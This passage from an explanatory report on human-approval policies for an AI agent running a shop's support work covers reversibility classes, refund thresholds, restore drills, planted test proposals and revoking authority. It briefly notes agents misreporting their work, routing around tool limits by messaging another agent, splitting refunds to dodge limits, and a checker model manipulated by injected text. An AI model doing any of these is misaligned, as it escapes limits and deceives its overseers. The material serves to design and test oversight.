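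*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for financial firms, ranks actions mainly by reversibility. It sorts them into twelve classes, from reading data (A1) to creating other agents (A12). Payments of any size are in class A9, irreversible, and a cap on the amount is only one of 55 controls that a firm can add. The ranking also reflects consequences, so blocking a card, which is partly reversible, ranks above notifying a customer, which is hard to reverse. Changes to permissions rank near the top, as "irreversible and risk-amplifying". An administrator can often undo such a change in seconds, so the amplified risk is the better reason for that rank.

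The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats reversibility as one of five factors that affect an action's impact. The others are the field the agent works in, its access to sensitive data, its access to external systems and the range of things it can do. IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or atypical. Users can add their own conditions, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

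OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses impact and type of function as its criteria. It recommends explicit user approval whenever a tool performs a financial, medical or administrative function. Under that rule, a €5 refund would need approval, but an e-mail that exposes a customer's address might not. OWASP also warns that attackers can overwhelm reviewers with requests, which is a reason not to apply the rule to every small refund.

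| Framework | What comes first | What the operator has to decide | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability guidance | Impact and reversibility | Which actions count as low, medium or high risk | None |
| AWS, security guidance | Type of operation | Which writes are low-risk, and how many reviewers the rest need | None |
| Hsu and colleagues | Reversibility, then consequences | Which classes to permit, and with which controls | Worked examples |
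| IMDA | Impact and likelihood of harm | How to weigh the factors and where to set thresholds | Case studies from companies |
| OWASP | Impact and type of function | Risk scores and thresholds | Attack scenarios |

None of them reports a test of whether its ordering prevents more harm than a value limit would. The nearest thing to evidence is IMDA's case study of Dayos, a software company that replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests alone. For another 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve. It takes no part in the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

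Its lowest tier also includes requests for access because it treats them as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read. The agent asks the requester to confirm its proposal, and a person who wants access they shouldn't have will confirm it. A reviewer audits a sample only every two weeks, which leaves plenty of time to copy files.

### A policy for the shop

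The frameworks leave the thresholds to the operator, so the shop has to set its own. This policy covers eleven actions, and its numbers are illustrative. The reversibility classes run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Novelty | Amount | Approver | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order on an open ticket | R0 | None | Routine | None | Fixed rule | None |
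| Draft an e-mail | R1 | The agent's drafts | Routine | None | Fixed rule | None |
| Send a reply to the customer on the ticket | R4 | One customer | Routine | None | Fixed rule for the address, second model for the text | None |
| Refund €60 to the original card | R3 | The shop and one customer | Routine | Up to €100 | Fixed rule | None |
| Refund €900 to the original card | R3 | The shop and one customer | Routine | €100 to €1,000 | Second model, then head of support | None |
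| Refund €12 to another card | R3 | The shop and one customer | New payee | Up to €100 | Second model, then head of support | One day, with a notice to the customer |
| Reorder returnable packaging | R2 | The shop | Routine, monthly | €4,000 | Second model, within a monthly budget | None |
| Change the return period on 3,000 orders | R3 | 3,000 customers | First time | None directly | Trial on a copy, second model, then head of support | 100 orders first, the rest a day later |
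| Delete 3,100 old customer records | Restorable for 35 days, then R4 | 3,100 customers | Rare | None | Owner and head of support | 35 days |
| Publish a notice on the website | R4 | Anyone | New text each time | None | Second model, then head of support | One hour on a private preview page |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | Easy to switch back, but not what the agent did meanwhile | Everything the new permission covers | New | None | Owner and head of support; the agent can only ask | At least a day, and no less than the wait for any action it unlocks |

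On a day with 300 tickets, the second model might stop six replies (2%) and send them to a person. With five refunds above €100 and two other requests, the head of support would get about 13 requests. If the agent asked about every tool call, there would be about 2,000.

### Where money still matters

The shop can derive its €100 limit from the expected-loss rule. A mistaken refund is hard to recover, so the loss is roughly the amount. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches half of the mistakes and a review costs €1, asking is worth its cost above

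$$\frac{c}{p \times a} = \frac{€1}{0.02 \times 0.5} = €100.$$

The €180 refund for the broken grinder would therefore go to the head of support, and refunds above €1,000 would go to the owner. The agent's small refunds also share a daily limit of €1,500, and a program adds them up across all sessions.

For the €4,000 packaging order, the price matters less than the expected loss if the order is wrong, allowing for the chance of returning it. With a 95% chance of noticing the mistake in time and a €25 return cost, that loss is about €224. Novelty matters because it changes the chance of a mistake. If one routine reorder in 200 is wrong, asking a person is worthwhile only when the expected loss from a wrong order is above €400, so the agent can place the order itself. If one first order in 20 from a new supplier is wrong, the threshold falls to €40, and the same order goes to the head of support.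 The routine order comes once a month, so an owner who would still rather review it can do so for €12 a year.

### When the criteria disagree

A program first checks that the action is within what the user and the shop's standing policy allow, and refuses it if not. It then gives the action a level for each criterion: 0 for a fixed rule, 1 for a second model, 2 for a person and 3 for two people and a wait. The action needs the highest of the four:

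$$\text{level} = \max(\text{reversibility}, \text{blast radius}, \text{novelty}, \text{remaining loss})$$

The €12 refund scores 0 for money and blast radius but 2 for reversibility and novelty, so it goes to a person. With a weighted average, three low scores could outweigh one high score, and GuardedAct's formula has the same weakness. If the program can't determine a value, such as the number of matching records, it uses the highest level for that criterion. Permanent deletions and changes to permissions always start at level 3, because a mistake in either can destroy records or disable the other checks.

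This rule alone would send every reply to a person for approval, so the policy keeps the exceptions for checked replies to the customer on an open ticket and for checked refunds of up to €100 to the original card. These exceptions are standing approvals. AWS recommends limiting such approvals to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, rather than approving a whole type of operation, and making them easy to revoke.

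Another exception lets the agent act in emergencies. It may lock an account that appears stolen or hide a page that exposes customer data, and must then notify the head of support. The policy lists these actions by name, so the agent can't decide for itself what counts as an emergency.

AWS also says a program should assign the levels, because a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could follow an instruction in that text to rate a request as low-risk. This is another reason to let the shop's second model raise a level but never lower one.

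### What one approval covers

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents, describes an approval that works once, for one exact action, and expires after 15 minutes. Just before the action runs, a program checks again that the facts behind the approval still hold. Suppose the head of support approves the €900 refund at 10:00, and at 10:08 the customer's bank takes the same €900 back through a chargeback. The approval would still be valid, but the program would check the order again, stop, and prepare a new request instead of paying the customer twice.

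Fifteen minutes is too short an approval period for actions with a built-in delay. Approval of the deletion has to last 35 days, which makes the final check before erasure more important.

Requests for approval also need a time limit. If the head of support doesn't answer within four hours, the request goes to the owner. If the owner doesn't answer by the next day, the request lapses and the program doesn't take the action.

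Afterwards, a program records what changed in the payment system or database and compares it with the approved action. The Replit case showed that an agent's own report isn't enough.

### Restore drills

The label R1 is correct only if the backup works, so the shop should restore a backup to a separate system every month. A program compares the number of orders in the restored copy with the number in the live database, and a person opens a few recent orders in the copy. The drill should also record how long the restore took and how old the newest restored order is. With such a drill, PocketOS would have learned before the deletion that its newest restorable copy was three months old.

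The person who would restore the data in an emergency should run the drill, using the credentials they would have then. If they need help from someone at the hosting company, the action is class R3. In some drills, a colleague should also make an edit after the agent's, to check that undoing the agent's edit preserves the colleague's.

After twelve successful monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. It would take 300 successes to show that the rate is below 1%, and the shop could collect them in about ten months by running an automatic restore every night.

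### Planted proposals

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how many dangerous requests the approvers catch by occasionally inserting clearly wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. The shop could plant a proposed refund with the right customer in its summary but someone else's account number in its arguments. It should test the fixed rules, the second model and the head of support separately on the same proposals, because the whole chain could get a good result even if one of them catches nothing.

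The head of support gets about 850 real requests in a quarter of 65 working days, so 40 planted ones would add roughly 5%. If the head of support catches 30 of the planted requests, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%, which is precise enough to show whether the assumed 50% is too high. The result may still overstate how well they catch real mistakes, because planting makes mistakes more frequent, and people look harder when they find mistakes more often.

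Staff should know that such tests happen. Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against using the results to punish people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established which results show that review is adequate in practice.

### Replaying old logs

Before changing a rule, the shop can run last quarter's tool calls through the new policy without executing them. A person then needs to review only the calls whose decision changes under the new policy.

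Suppose the owner wants to raise the limit for unassisted refunds from €100 to €150. The log contains 180 refunds in that range. The head of support stopped two wrong ones, which would have cost €250 together, and missed a third. Reviewing all 180 cost €180, so the €100 limit saved a net €70. That difference is too small to show which limit is better, since three mistakes in 180 are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 5%. But the replay gives the owner no reason to raise the limit.

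The log has to contain the facts that the policy uses, such as whether a backup existed that day and how many records matched, because a program can't reliably reconstruct them months later. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded run continues as if the call had succeeded. The shop can learn more by running both policies side by side for two weeks and enforcing only the old one, but this still doesn't show how the agent would respond to the new policy's refusals. For that, the shop has to enforce the new policy on a small share of live tickets.

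### Rechecking labels after a change

A program can save a fingerprint of each tool's description and arguments and check every day that it still matches. If anything differs, the tool becomes R4 until someone rates it again. For example, an update to the refund tool might add an optional argument for a different payment method. The old rule was written when every refund went back to the original card, so it would no longer protect the shop.

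A provider can also change what a tool does without changing its description. Railway extended its undo window to API deletions after the PocketOS incident, and another provider could shorten its own. The shop therefore has to repeat its undo tests even when the fingerprints match.

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools stay the same. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reports that the agent then found the cause of a fault before any person had arrived, and asked another agent over Slack, a workplace chat service, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. The outcome was good, and Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, considers it a success for the controls. But the agent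 had used an ordinary permission to send messages to obtain work that its own tools could not do, and a log of approved tools would have shown no change.

IMDA recommends a lighter review for small changes, such as refinements to a prompt, than for a new model. That is reasonable for changes in phrasing, but not for changes to sentences that set limits. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that deleting such a sentence could greatly raise an approver's miss rate, so the shop should repeat the test with planted proposals after any edit to its standing policy.

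### Measures and the failures they reveal

The shop can follow the policy's performance with five measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Planted dangerous proposals that an approver let through, divided by all those planted |
| Needless blocks | Correct actions that an approver refused, divided by all correct actions the approver considered |
| Approvals per task | Requests to people, divided by tickets |
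| Time to notice | Time from a wrong action to the first report of it, compared with the undo window |
| Share undone | Mistakes the shop fully reversed or made good, divided by all mistakes on actions labeled R1 or R2 |

If reviewers stop reading, the miss rate rises and their answers get faster. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, since a low rate may mean they approve automatically. But a low rate can also mean that few proposals are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, and someone who barely looks might approve the same share. Only the miss rate on the planted proposals shows which kind of reviewer it is.

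A rule that is too strict increases needless blocks and approvals per task without lowering the miss rate. A fall in approvals per task can mean that the policy has improved or that the agent has started splitting refunds to stay below the limit, so the shop should check whether refunds per order have risen at the same time.

The last two measures help show why a recovery failed. If the shop notices mistakes in time but can't undo them, a backup has failed or a label is wrong. If reports arrive only after the undo window has closed, the notices are going to the wrong people or nobody is reading them.

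The time to notice includes only mistakes that someone noticed, so it can look excellent when no one is checking. To find the others, someone should inspect 50 randomly chosen completed actions every week. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the undo window. A weekly check suits the packaging supplier's 30-day returns, but it would find most mistaken deletions on Railway after the 48-hour window had closed, so deletions with such short windows need a daily check.

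### Widening authority

A new agent should start with little authority. OWASP calls this "least agency" in its separate list of risks for agents, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. According to Clinton, Anthropic usually gives a small group access, watches the records and then expands access. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, similarly began by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools.

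The shop can calculate how much evidence it needs before it stops asking about a kind of action. If someone has checked $n$ such actions and found no mistakes, the true rate is probably below $3/n$. Asking stops being worthwhile when the rate is below $c/(aR)$, where $R$ is the remaining loss from a mistake. The shop therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{3aR}{c}$$

actions without a mistake. With a €1 review that catches half of the mistakes, that means 225 refunds of €150, or 1,500 refunds of €1,000. If the shop finds one mistake among the €150 refunds, it needs about 356 in total. Before permanently deleting records without asking, when a mistake would cost €20,000, it would need 30,000 clean deletions. A small shop will never collect that many, so an approval for deletions should be permanent.

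Even 225 refunds would take almost four months at two a day. Hsu and colleagues let the assurance for their two example agents expire after one month, or earlier if the model, the tools or the controls change. The shop would process only about 60 refunds in that month. If each new model resets the count, the shop may never gather enough evidence about occasional actions. Replaying old tickets with the new model can recover some of that evidence, but the shop should expect to widen the agent's authority mainly for actions it takes many times a day.

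Each change should cover only one kind of action, because a good record on refunds is no evidence that the agent will handle deletions well. The change should apply to perhaps 10% of tickets at first.

### Withdrawing authority

The shop should withdraw authority faster than it grants it, since a needless withdrawal usually costs only some extra work. A program can act on most of these events without waiting for a meeting:

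| Event | What changes at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| A restore drill fails | Actions that rely on that backup go to a person | A successful restore |
| A tool's description or arguments change | The tool becomes R4 | A new rating and a new undo test |
| An out-of-scope action takes effect | The agent loses write access to that tool | The owner finds the cause, and a replay shows that the policy now stops the action |
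| Small refunds reach the daily total | All further refunds that day go to a person | The head of support checks the day's refunds |
| The shop adopts a new model | Limits return to their starting values | A replay, then a trial on a small share of tickets |

If reviewers start missing more errors, the shop should first try to improve the review by sending the reviewer fewer requests, improving the approval screen or adding a second signer. The expected-loss rule alone would instead let the agent refund more without review. For example, if the head of support's catch rate fell from 50% to 20%, the rule would raise the limit for unassisted refunds from €100 to €250, because each review would prevent less loss.

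Withdrawing the agent's authority can also overload people. If the second model that checks replies fails, 300 e-mails a day would go to the head of support, who would need ten hours to handle them at two minutes each. The policy should name a fallback, such as letting the agent write drafts that several clerks check and send.

The owner also needs a way to stop the agent by hand. Clinton describes three switches in Anthropic's product. One disconnects every outside system, one removes a group's access, and one blocks writing to a single system. The shop could use the third to stop refunds while the agent keeps answering customers. The shop should test all three during a quiet hour, including on tasks already in progress.
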